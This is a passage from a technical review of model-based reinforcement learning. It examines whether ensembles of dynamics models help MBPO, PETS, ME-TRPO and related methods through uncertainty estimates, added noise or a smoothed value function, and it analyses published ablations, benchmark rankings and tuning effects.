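Frauenknecht and colleagues compared Infoprop with two methods that use per-step resampling. MBPO, the method from *When to Trust Your Model*, trains soft actor-critic on short simulated rollouts that start from recorded states. MACURA uses the model's uncertainty to set the length of its rollouts. On most of the MuJoCo tasks, Infoprop learned from less data than MBPO and reached clearly higher returns, and it matched or outperformed MACURA. On Hopper, Infoprop's simulated states matched the real ones more closely than those of the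 other two methods, even though its rollouts could run to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO and 10 for MACURA.

This counts against the idea that the benefit comes from noise alone, since a method with less noise did better. But Infoprop also stops rollouts based on disagreement, which may account for most of its lead over MBPO. MACURA also uses uncertainty to stop rollouts but keeps the noise, and it sometimes did as well as Infoprop. The comparison suggests that the noise is unnecessary once disagreement decides where to stop, but it doesn't show that the noise was harmful. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* also supports a stopping rule, because without one its method did worse than its baseline, even though it still had an ensemble.

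However, one result suggests that noise may help the policy. On Humanoid, training with Infoprop was unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the main cause is probably that the value network overfits, a problem they had seen before when training on high-quality simulated data. If they are right, the noise in ordinary rollouts prevents some of the overfitting that occurs with cleaner data. They also mention other possible causes, including sudden changes in the simulated data early in training.

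In a 2026 position paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a policy trained with Infoprop raced a real one-wheeled robot after 11 minutes of real experience and clearly beat a conventional controller. They kept the randomness that the networks model as part of the robot's own behavior, which they say gives the policy useful variation to train on. Leaving out the noise from disagreement between the networks evidently doesn't prevent success on hardware, but the paper has no run with that noise for comparison.

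### Errors that a steep value function amplifies

*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) gives the most detailed version of the noise explanation, attributing the ensemble's benefit to a smoother value function. MBPO trains its value network, which estimates the future reward from each state, on targets of the form $r + \gamma V(s')$. Here $s'$ is the next state that the model predicts, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. An error in $s'$ therefore affects the target only through its effect on $V(s')$.

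The *Lipschitz constant* of a function limits how steep it can be. It is the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that causes it:

$$L = \sup_{x \ne y} \frac{|V(x)-V(y)|}{\|x-y\|}$$

The local version considers only pairs of points close to states in the data. If the value changes by 3 between two states that are 0.1 apart, the constant is at least 30. A prediction error of 0.02 can change the value by up to 0.6 if the constant is 30, and by up to 20 if it is 1,000. The paper calls the resulting squared error in the target the *value-aware model error*.

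Its theorem puts these pieces together. Suppose the best available network has an average prediction error of $\epsilon$. With enough data, the trained network's error is at most about $2\epsilon$, so the error in the value is at most $2\epsilon L$. As the data and the number of training iterations grow, the distance between the learned values and the best possible ones is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\max_k \delta_k + 4\epsilon^2 L^2\right)$$

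The constant $C$ measures how far the states that matter differ from those in the data, and $\delta_k$ is the error that remains after fitting the value network in iteration $k$. Cutting $L$ to a tenth cuts the last term to a hundredth. But a network forced to be very smooth can't fit a value function that changes abruptly, so $\delta_k$ rises. On an inverted pendulum, performance was best with limits on $L$ between 1,000 and 4,000.

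The bound supports the direction of the argument but not much more. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction in front is $19{,}800C$, so the bound will usually be far larger than any real return. The proof also seems to apply a limit on the average prediction error to individual predictions. This matters because a limit on the average still allows large errors in individual predictions, and those are the errors a policy exploits.

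The theorem isn't about ensembles either. It relates to them because training with an ensemble gives the value network varied versions of the same transition, much as image classifiers train on shifted copies of a picture. The variation comes from the choice of member and from the noise each member predicts. Suppose the value jumps from 0 to 10 at the boundary between falling and staying upright. With a deterministic model, two actions that lead to points 0.01 on either side of the boundary get values of 0 and 10. If the model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average values are 4.6 and 5.4, so the value network learns a gradual change across the boundary.

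To test this, the researchers ran MBPO on Humanoid, using eight seeds and four types of model: one deterministic network, one probabilistic network, seven deterministic networks and seven probabilistic networks. The seven probabilistic networks performed much better than the other three types. Their squared prediction error was similar to that of the single deterministic network, but the value network trained on them had a much lower estimated Lipschitz constant and a much lower value-aware error.

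Prediction accuracy therefore doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage on Humanoid, but smoothness might. The single probabilistic network adds noise without any disagreement between models, and it didn't perform as well as the ensemble, which is evidence against the idea that any noise would work equally well. However, nobody matched the amount of noise to the ensemble's, so the single network may have had too little.

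### One smoothed model against the ensemble

If the ensemble helps by smoothing the value function, smoothing it directly should work with a single network. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* tries two ways of doing so.

*Spectral normalisation* limits how much each layer of the value network can stretch the difference between two inputs. If the limit is 20 per layer and the network has three layers of weights, its Lipschitz constant is at most 8,000 everywhere.

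For each state in the training data, *robust regularisation* looks for the state within 0.1 in each coordinate whose value differs most, and penalises the squared difference. This is adversarial noise, because the method chooses the disturbance to do as much harm as possible.

The table gives MBPO's scores. Both smoothing methods use a single deterministic model, and their scores are the best over the settings tried.

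| Task | Single model | Probabilistic ensemble | Spectral normalisation | Robust regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,236 | 4,385 | 4,447 | 4,515 |
| Half Cheetah | 10,519 | 10,648 | 10,763 | 10,982 |
| Ant | 1,684 | 4,290 | not usable | 4,592 |
| Humanoid | 468 | 4,235 | 712 | 5,123 |
| Hopper | 2,432 | 3,278 | 3,364 | 3,213 |

The published table labels its first two columns as two kinds of ensemble, which contradicts the paper's text and doesn't fit the learning curves the paper describes. The labels above fit both. The published spectral normalisation scores for Ant are identical to those for Walker, so the Ant scores are probably a mistake.

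Robust regularisation beat the ensemble on four of the five tasks and came close on Hopper. Tuning doesn't explain this, because a single penalty weight of 0.1 would have beaten the ensemble on the same four tasks. The method uses no information about where the model lacks data, so in this setting, at least, a policy can reach the ensemble's scores without an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Robust regularisation also took about three quarters of the ensemble's computing time.

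Spectral normalisation shows that smoothness alone is not enough. It failed on Humanoid, where its best score was 712. On Walker, it matched the value-aware error of robust regularisation only when the limit was so strict that the policy became much worse. A value network has to be steep in some places and smooth in others, but a global limit constrains it equally everywhere. An ensemble adds most of its variation where its members disagree, so the location of the noise may matter even if its only effect is to smooth the value function.

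Both smoothing methods helped only slightly on Ant and Walker when added to soft actor-critic without a learned model. The large gains with a model therefore seem to come from offsetting the model's errors, not a general weakness of the value network.

Methods with equal scores may still work for different reasons. An ensemble might raise the return by keeping the policy away from the model's errors, while robust regularisation might raise it by making the value network less sensitive to those errors. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by adding robust regularisation to the full ensemble. If both methods work by smoothing, the combination should gain little.

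The experiments also limited every simulated rollout to a single step. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes most of the problem the 2018 methods addressed, because errors can't build up over one step. It also makes resampling the ensemble member at each step equivalent to using one member for the whole rollout. The model's errors can still reach the policy through the value targets, so the value function's large effect isn't surprising.

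### Methods without a value function

The smoothing account can't explain PETS directly, because PETS has no value function whose steepness could amplify an error in the next state.

ME-TRPO is nearly as clear a case, since Kurutach and colleagues describe no value network. TRPO implementations often subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected return, to reduce noise in the gradient. Even if ME-TRPO's code does this, a plain baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so smoothing the baseline wouldn't change which behaviour the simulated returns favour.

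The broader idea of smoothing could still apply. Noise in a rollout can smooth the return as a function of the actions, as in the example of the false spot. That would be a different mechanism, and the Humanoid experiments with MBPO don't test it.

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, use a setup closer to PETS, with no value function in the planner and a fixed ensemble member for each rollout. They point out that probabilistic networks can't be detecting real randomness in a deterministic simulator. They attribute the networks' main benefit there partly to the method's minimum predicted variance, which keeps some noise in every prediction and so reduces the risk of exploitation. They also cite earlier work in which one fixed variance for all states did as well as one that varied by state.

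This result is some of the best support for the noise explanation outside MBPO, since a fixed variance doesn't depend on where the model is wrong. But it concerns the noise that a network predicts, not the disagreement between networks. In Lutter and colleagues' planner, ensembles of probabilistic networks clearly beat single ones on most tasks, so a single network's noise was not a substitute for the ensemble there.

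Neither noise nor an ensemble was enough to prevent exploitation on the hardest task, the humanoid. The planner found action sequences that made the robot float in mid-air in the learned model, whether the ensemble was deterministic or probabilistic.

### The control that would decide it

A direct test would train policies on a single network with added noise. The noise would have the same average size as the ensemble's disagreement but would not depend on where the networks disagree. If these policies did as well as those trained with the ensemble, noise would be enough to explain the ensemble's benefit. If they did worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because a single network's predictions are also less accurate than the average of five networks' predictions.

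A better design would keep all five networks and compare four kinds of rollout:

| Rollout | Average of five networks | Noise | Noise larger where members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step resampling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean prediction | Yes | No | – |
| Mean prediction with shuffled noise | Yes | Yes | No |
| One network with shuffled noise | No | Yes | No |

For the shuffled noise, the experimenter would record how much the ensemble members disagree at each step of a run with resampling, then apply the same amounts of noise at randomly chosen steps of another run. The total noise would be equal, but it would no longer increase when the policy moved into unfamiliar states. The amounts would have to come from a separate run because, if they came from the policy's own rollouts, the overall noise would rise whenever the policy strayed from the data, preserving some of the information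 the control is meant to remove.

In the example of the two spots, suppose nine landings in ten are near the data, with noise of 0.05, and one in ten is far from it, with noise of 0.5. Spreading the same total variance evenly gives a standard deviation of 0.165 everywhere. The false spot then has an average reward of 9.1 and the real one 2.3, so the policy chooses the false one. If exploits were narrow and real solutions broad, the shuffled noise might work as well as resampling. The experiment should therefore cover several tasks and record the gap between predicted and real return as well as the scores.

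No published study appears to have run this control, including in 2025 and 2026. The closest is a small test on Walker in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, which replaced the adversarial noise in robust regularisation with uniform random noise. Random noise reduced the value-aware error somewhat and scored slightly better than no noise, but far worse than adversarial noise. However, the noise was added to the value network's training loss, not to the rollouts, and was not scaled to how much an ensemble would have disagreed.

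## How much of the measured gain came from the ensemble

Whether an ensemble works through uncertainty or noise matters only if the ensemble accounts for much of the improvement. Each of the 2018 methods changed more than the number of networks. ME-TRPO also replaced the optimiser, PETS added a variance output and a better search, and MB-MPO changed the objective and the way it collects data. Experiments that separate these changes mostly find that the ensemble helps, but on several tasks something else helped more.

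### A better optimiser before any ensemble

The plain loop that Kurutach and colleagues started from trains its policy by *backpropagation through time*, which works backwards through every step of a rollout in the learned model to find how each policy weight affects the predicted return. The gradient contains a product with one factor per step. If every factor were 1.1, the product over 100 steps would be about 13,800, and if every factor were 0.9, it would be about 0.00003. Capping the gradient's size prevents very large gradients but not very small ones, and the policy can then get stuck in a bad local optimum.

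Backpropagation also uses the model's slopes, which the training loss doesn't measure. Suppose a network's error is $0.01\sin(1000a)$, where $a$ is the action. The error never exceeds 0.01, so the network looks accurate on held-out data, but its slope is wrong by up to 10. TRPO avoids this problem because it needs only simulated rollouts.

Kurutach and colleagues compared the optimisers using a single network. Methods that use the network only as a simulator were more stable than backpropagation and reached much better final performance. TRPO did best across the tasks. This part of the improvement over the plain loop did not come from the ensemble.

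The paper then kept TRPO and varied the number of networks. It didn't test an ensemble with backpropagation, the older optimiser. Averaging over five networks would cancel some of their slope errors, so the ensemble might have helped backpropagation even more than it helped TRPO.

### From one network to twenty

ME-TRPO's returns kept rising as the ensemble grew from 1 network to 5, 10 and 20. The improvement was clearest on Half Cheetah and Ant. Kurutach and colleagues explain that these robots need more complex dynamics models, which leaves a policy more errors to exploit. The paper reports these results as learning curves without final scores, so it doesn't give a percentage for the ensemble's contribution.

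The continued improvement up to 20 networks is a little surprising. In the toy example of 100 worthless policies, going from five members to 20 reduced the illusory gain only from 1.9 to 1.8 when the members' errors had a correlation of 0.5. Either the real networks' errors were less correlated than that, or the larger ensemble helped in another way.

The vote that ends each round is a likely source of the gain. It uses the same networks as the rollouts, and a policy change with no real effect is much less likely to pass with 20 voters than with five. Running the rollouts with five networks and the vote with 20 would separate the effect of the vote from that of the rollouts.

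Wang and colleagues tried the same four ensemble sizes in their benchmark and recommend five as a generally good setting.

### Four types of model in PETS

Chua and colleagues compared PETS's model with three simpler ones. The four models differ in whether they use one network or five, and in whether each network outputs a variance. This table gives their overall ranking by final performance:

| | Mean only | Mean and variance |
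|---|---|---|
| One network | 4th | 2nd |
| Five networks | 3rd | 1st |

The full model, an ensemble of five networks with variance outputs, was best on every task except the cart-pole. Ensembling improved networks with and without a variance output, but giving a single network a variance output helped more than adding four networks without one.

The margin is small. Chua and colleagues describe the two middle models as close seconds and report the results only as bar charts. Still, the ensemble was probably not the larger of the two improvements to the model. They also note that PETS far outperforms the controller of Nagabandi and colleagues, which corresponds to the weakest model in the table, and take this as evidence for estimating uncertainty. But that gap combines the effects of the ensemble and the variance output.

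### Predicting noise where there is almost none

The variance output helped even without added noise, which is puzzling because MuJoCo is nearly deterministic. The benefit makes sense in a noisy environment, and when Chua and colleagues added noise of up to 20% of the action range, ensembles with a variance output performed better and more consistently than ensembles without one.

One explanation is that the variance output changes which errors most affect training. Suppose the network's prediction is off by 1 when a foot hits the ground and by 0.1 while the leg swings freely. With squared error, the gradient on the first prediction is ten times as large. With a variance output, the gradient is the error divided by the variance. If the network has learned variances of 1 and 0.01, the gradient is 1 for the impact and 10 for the swing, so training concentrates on the smooth motion that the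 network can predict.

Lutter and colleagues similarly argue that a variance that depends on the state lets a network of limited size give up precision in some states to gain it in others. This would help even if the environment contained no randomness.

Their experiments also suggest that the choice of training loss matters. They compared the usual one-step loss with a multi-step loss, which feeds the network's predictions back into it for several steps and penalises the error at each step. Ensembles with a variance output beat deterministic ensembles trained with the one-step loss, but deterministic ensembles trained with the multi-step loss did as well or better.

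PETS's ranking may therefore partly reflect a weakness of training on one-step squared errors, rather than a need to represent noise. The best multi-step loss covered only three to five steps, although the planner looked ahead 50 steps or more on some tasks. Extending the loss over more steps kept reducing the prediction error, but the planner's reward eventually fell. Kurutach and colleagues found no significant benefit from multi-step training in ME-TRPO, so the benefit may depend on the task or on how the method uses the model.

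### How close one network gets to the true simulator

The same study most directly estimates what additional networks contribute to a planner. Lutter and colleagues used five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots. For each task, they collected 500 episodes from a model-free agent at five stages of its training. They tuned the planner on the true simulator, fixed its settings, and then replaced the simulator with different learned models.

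A single network already worked reasonably well on four of the tasks. An ensemble of deterministic networks trained with the multi-step loss doubled the reward on one task, in which the robot has to swing a ball into a cup. On the others, it added at most 20%, which made little visible difference to the behaviour. Networks with a variance output benefited more, and their ensembles clearly beat single networks on every task except the cart-pole. Using more than five networks brought only marginal further gains for both types.

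Planning with the best learned models earned only slightly less reward than planning with the true simulator, except on the humanoid. Planners using the learned models still overestimated future rewards more often. In the cup task, the planner sometimes tried to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. The networks predicted the collision correctly along ordinary trajectories, but the search found actions for which they failed to predict it.

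The data probably made this an easy test for a single network, because they included the movements of a well-trained agent and the planner could find a good solution close to familiar states. The 2018 methods begin with random or poor behaviour, when networks can disagree more. But because the dataset was fixed, the planner could not correct an error by acting on it and collecting new data, which would make a guard more valuable.

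An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation as one network of the same size. Lutter and colleagues do not establish whether the ensemble would still do better if both used the same amount of computation.

### More members in MB-MPO

Clavera and colleagues varied the number of networks in MB-MPO on Half Cheetah. More networks gave higher returns, but the gains shrank as the amount of computation grew. The paper again shows only learning curves, and only for this one robot.

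Ensemble size affects more in MB-MPO than in the other two methods, because each additional network adds a task for the policy to adapt to and an adapted policy that collects real data. Collecting data with the adapted policies itself produced a 12% gain on this robot. A larger ensemble could therefore raise the return by making the data more varied, even if averaging over more networks did nothing to prevent exploitation.

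The test without adaptation keeps the ensemble, so it measures the effect of adaptation instead. Neither experiment gives the return of the same method with only one network. That version would be odd, since the policy would be learning to adapt to the only model it ever trains on.

### One planner with different models

Wang and colleagues ran a benchmark that helps separate the effect of PETS's model from the effect of its search. They gave each method 200,000 real steps and four seeds on each of the 18 tasks, with episodes of 1,000 steps for most robots. They tested random search with a single network, random search with PETS's model, and full PETS, which searches with the cross-entropy method. They also ran random search with MuJoCo's true dynamics.

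| Task | Single network, random search | PETS model, random search | PETS model, better search | True dynamics, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 421 | 967 | 2,795 | 816 |
| Hopper | −2,492 | −1,470 | 1,125 | −2,467 |
| Walker2D | −2,060 | 313 | 260 | −1,641 |
| Ant | 536 | 1,852 | 1,166 | 2,709 |
| SlimHumanoid | −99 | 2,055 | 1,472 | 8,074 |

On Half Cheetah, PETS's model accounts for 546 of the 2,374 points of improvement, or 23%, and better search accounts for the rest. The split is similar on Hopper. On the other three robots, the model accounts for the whole improvement, and the search that helped on Half Cheetah and Hopper lowered the score.

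These gains come from the whole PETS model, not just the ensemble, because the single network also lacks a variance output. If Chua and colleagues' ranking holds here, the variance output may account for at least half of them.

The last column raises another problem, because random search did better with PETS's model than with the true dynamics on Half Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. Greater accuracy can't explain this, since no model is more accurate than the true dynamics. On Walker2D, switching from the single network to the true dynamics added only 419 points, while switching to PETS's model added 2,373. Perhaps averaged predictions make the return smoother and therefore easier for a weak search to improve. The two planners may also have differed in some detail of their code.

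Ant and SlimHumanoid are easier to interpret because PETS's model falls between the single network and the true dynamics. It closed 61% of the gap on Ant and 26% on SlimHumanoid.

PETS's model had a higher average score than the single network under random search on only eight of the 18 tasks. These were all seven robot locomotion tasks with fixed-length episodes and one of the six small tasks, several of which the single network already solved. It scored lower on all five tasks in which an episode can end early, such as when the robot falls. Model-based methods generally struggled with early endings, and Wang and colleagues tried several ways of including them in simulated rollouts without success. Many differences are within the error bars, but the pattern suggests the PETS model helps mainly on robots that are hard to model.

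The benchmark also supports the earlier finding that particles add little. For PETS, Wang and colleagues recommend planning with the average prediction of five probabilistic networks, without particles. This setting performed about as well as the particle versions and took about 5 hours on Half Cheetah, compared with 68 hours for distribution sampling.

### The rankings and the case of SLBO

Wang and colleagues also ranked ten model-based methods on every task. If ensembles were the main reason for success, the methods that use them should rank clearly above the others.

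| Method | Uses an ensemble | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| PETS with the cross-entropy method | Yes | 4.0 |
| SLBO | Unclear | 4.0 |
| MB-MPO | Yes | 4.7 |
| PETS with random search | Yes | 4.8 |
| SVG | No | 4.8 |
| Random search with one network | No | 5.2 |
| Nagabandi and colleagues' hybrid | No | 5.5 |
| ME-TRPO | Yes | 5.7 |

The two remaining methods, PILCO and guided policy search (an older method built on simple local models), both ranked lower. Ensemble methods took some of the top places, but the spread among them is wider than their average lead over the three network methods without an ensemble. One ensemble method, ME-TRPO, ranked below random search with one network.

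Mean ranks are a crude measure because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. SVG also uses its dynamics model very differently from the others. It computes the policy's gradient along real trajectories, so it has little need for an ensemble to keep the policy from exploiting model errors in long simulated rollouts.

SLBO is a variant of ME-TRPO that trains its dynamics model on multi-step errors and has a theoretical guarantee that the policy keeps improving. It reached joint first place in the benchmark, but possibly not with a single network. Wang and colleagues tuned SLBO and ME-TRPO over the same settings, which included ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 networks, and they recommend five for both. SLBO's scores are therefore not evidence that a method can do without an ensemble.

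If both methods used five networks, the ensemble can't explain SLBO's better rank. Much of SLBO's lead comes from the tasks that can end early. It beat ME-TRPO on all five, but ME-TRPO scored higher on eight of the other 13 tasks, including Half Cheetah and Hopper.

### A plateau that more data didn't remove

If disagreement mostly reflected a lack of data, five times as much data should bring the learned models close to the true dynamics. Wang and colleagues continued training on four robots to a million real steps:

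| Method | Half Cheetah | Walker2D | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | 2,876 | 1,932 | 288 | 1,675 |
| ME-TRPO | 2,673 | −2,947 | 948 | 263 |
| MB-MPO | 4,513 | −1,794 | −495 | 811 |
| SLBO | 2,041 | 1,372 | 2,963 | 514 |
| Soft actor-critic (model-free) | 6,096 | 3,941 | 3,020 | 2,990 |
| True dynamics with PETS's search | 14,777 | 7,720 | 3,232 | 12,115 |

With the additional 800,000 steps, PETS gained only 3% on Half Cheetah, and its score on Hopper fell from 1,125 to 288. The same search with the true dynamics did far better on all four robots, so the search can't be the main limit. The true-dynamics score on Half Cheetah is uncertain, though, because its standard deviation is almost as large as its mean.

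Wang and colleagues call this plateau the *dynamics bottleneck* and offer two explanations. One is that prediction errors grow over a rollout and carry it into unfamiliar states. The other is that the policy and the model settle into a bad equilibrium, in which the policy collects only data that supports its current behaviour. Errors shared by all members of the ensemble could also cause a plateau.

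The long runs include no matching methods with a single network, so the plateau doesn't show that the ensembles failed to help. Even with the ensembles, though, most of the gap to the true dynamics remained on nearly every robot.

### Tuning as a hidden source of gains

A method can also look better because its designers, or the people who benchmark it, tried more settings. Wang and colleagues searched a separate grid for each method and reported the setting with the best average performance. Multiplying out the listed options gives very different numbers of combinations:

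| Method | Combinations in the grid |
|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 1 (default settings) |
| MB-MPO | 27 |
| Random search with one network | 30 |
| PETS with random search | 126 |
| ME-TRPO and SLBO | 160 |
| PETS with the cross-entropy method | 378 |

Choosing the best setting inflates the score, just as choosing the best-looking of 100 worthless policies does. With PETS's model and random search, the Half Cheetah score had a standard deviation of 472, so an average over four seeds has a standard error of about 236. If all 126 combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look about 600 points better than it is, which is more than the 546 points by which PETS's model beat the single network.

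This is a worst case, because some settings really are better than others and a large grid may find them. The same calculation for Walker2D gives about 640 points, far less than the observed gap of 2,373. Tuning could therefore explain the model's apparent benefit on Half Cheetah but not on Walker2D.

The tuning grids also make two other results more convincing. MB-MPO ranked above ME-TRPO with a much smaller search, so heavier tuning doesn't explain its higher rank. Soft actor-critic, with its default settings, beat all the model-based methods on all four robots at a million steps.

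Tuning also mattered in offline reinforcement learning, where Lu and colleagues' scores depended heavily on it.

Lutter and colleagues controlled for tuning better than most researchers. They tuned each type of model separately by random search and chose the planner's settings on the true simulator to avoid favouring any learned model. Under these conditions, several quite different designs reached similar rewards. Part of the advantage that researchers attribute to one design may therefore come from testing the others with unsuitable settings.

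### MBPO's short rollouts

MBPO uses the same kind of ensemble as PETS, but its short rollouts from recorded states give the simulated robot little time to drift from the data. *When to Trust Your Model* shows theoretically how much protection these rollouts can give even without an ensemble.

The theory bounds how much a policy's true return can fall below the return predicted with rollouts of $k$ steps. Apart from a constant factor, the bound simplifies to

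$$\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error under the new policy, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Longer rollouts shrink the first term because they replace old behaviour with the new policy's, but they increase the second. One more step improves the bound if $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$.

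With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best rollout length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05 and 11 steps for an error of 0.09. If the error exceeds 0.1, it is best not to use the model. An earlier version of the bound used a worst-case assumption about how the model generalises to a new policy, and it always gave a best length of zero. Measurements of real networks justified the more optimistic version, since their errors grew more slowly with policy changes when they had more training data.

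The experiments used full episodes of 1,000 steps. On Ant, MBPO reached in 300,000 real steps what soft actor-critic reached in 3 million. It also learned faster than PETS and SLBO. Several ablations on Hopper examine where the improvement came from:

- **No model:** soft actor-critic with as many updates per real step learned only slightly faster than usual and couldn't match MBPO.
- **One-step rollouts throughout:** this kept much of the benefit, although gradually increasing the length from 1 to 15 steps worked best.
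- **Rollouts of 200 steps:** the model was still accurate enough to learn from, but the policy did worse than with shorter rollouts.
- **Rollouts of 500 steps:** the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

The policy's predicted and real returns on Hopper were also highly correlated. On the other robots, the model tended to underestimate the return, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates. *When to Trust Your Model* concludes that an ensemble combined with short rollouts is enough to prevent exploitation, but these ablations vary only the rollouts, not the number of networks.

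*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* compares an ensemble with a single network, using one-step rollouts. The ensemble was barely better on Half Cheetah but far better on Humanoid. Short rollouts therefore don't always make the ensemble redundant, although smoothing the value function can replace it on most of the robots.

### What model-based agents use now

Ensembles of dynamics models are still common in 2025 and 2026 in research that, like the 2018 work, uses networks to predict a robot's measured state from limited data. Infoprop and the safe planner of Kaypak and colleagues each use an ensemble. Ensembles are also common in offline reinforcement learning, for example in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*.

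Unlike ME-TRPO and PETS, most of these methods stop a rollout when the members disagree, reject an action sequence if any particle becomes unsafe, or train a policy that can adapt to whichever member is closest to reality. Few rely on a plain average over the members to prevent exploitation.

Several of the best-known general-purpose agents don't use a dynamics ensemble. The Dreamer agents learn one recurrent network that predicts a compressed internal (*latent*) state instead of the robot's measurements. In 2021, DreamerV2's model was the only learned model Lutter and colleagues knew of that could simulate a humanoid stably. They attributed its success to much more data, continued data collection and the recurrent latent model.

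TD-MPC2, the model-based method in the 2026 comparison with PPO, also plans with a single latent dynamics network, but it uses an ensemble to estimate future reward. With these estimates, it needs to plan only a few steps ahead, which limits how far errors in the dynamics can build up, much as short rollouts do in MBPO. The remaining danger is that the planner exploits errors in the reward estimates, which come from the ensemble.

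Other latent planners, such as those in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* and *Beyond Policy Alignment*, penalise unfamiliar states or disagreement about future reward.

The success of agents with a single dynamics network shows that agents can perform well without an ensemble, but it is weak evidence about whether an ensemble would help these agents. Training five copies of a large network that processes images takes a lot of compute, and these agents often have far more data than the 3,000 steps ME-TRPO starts with.
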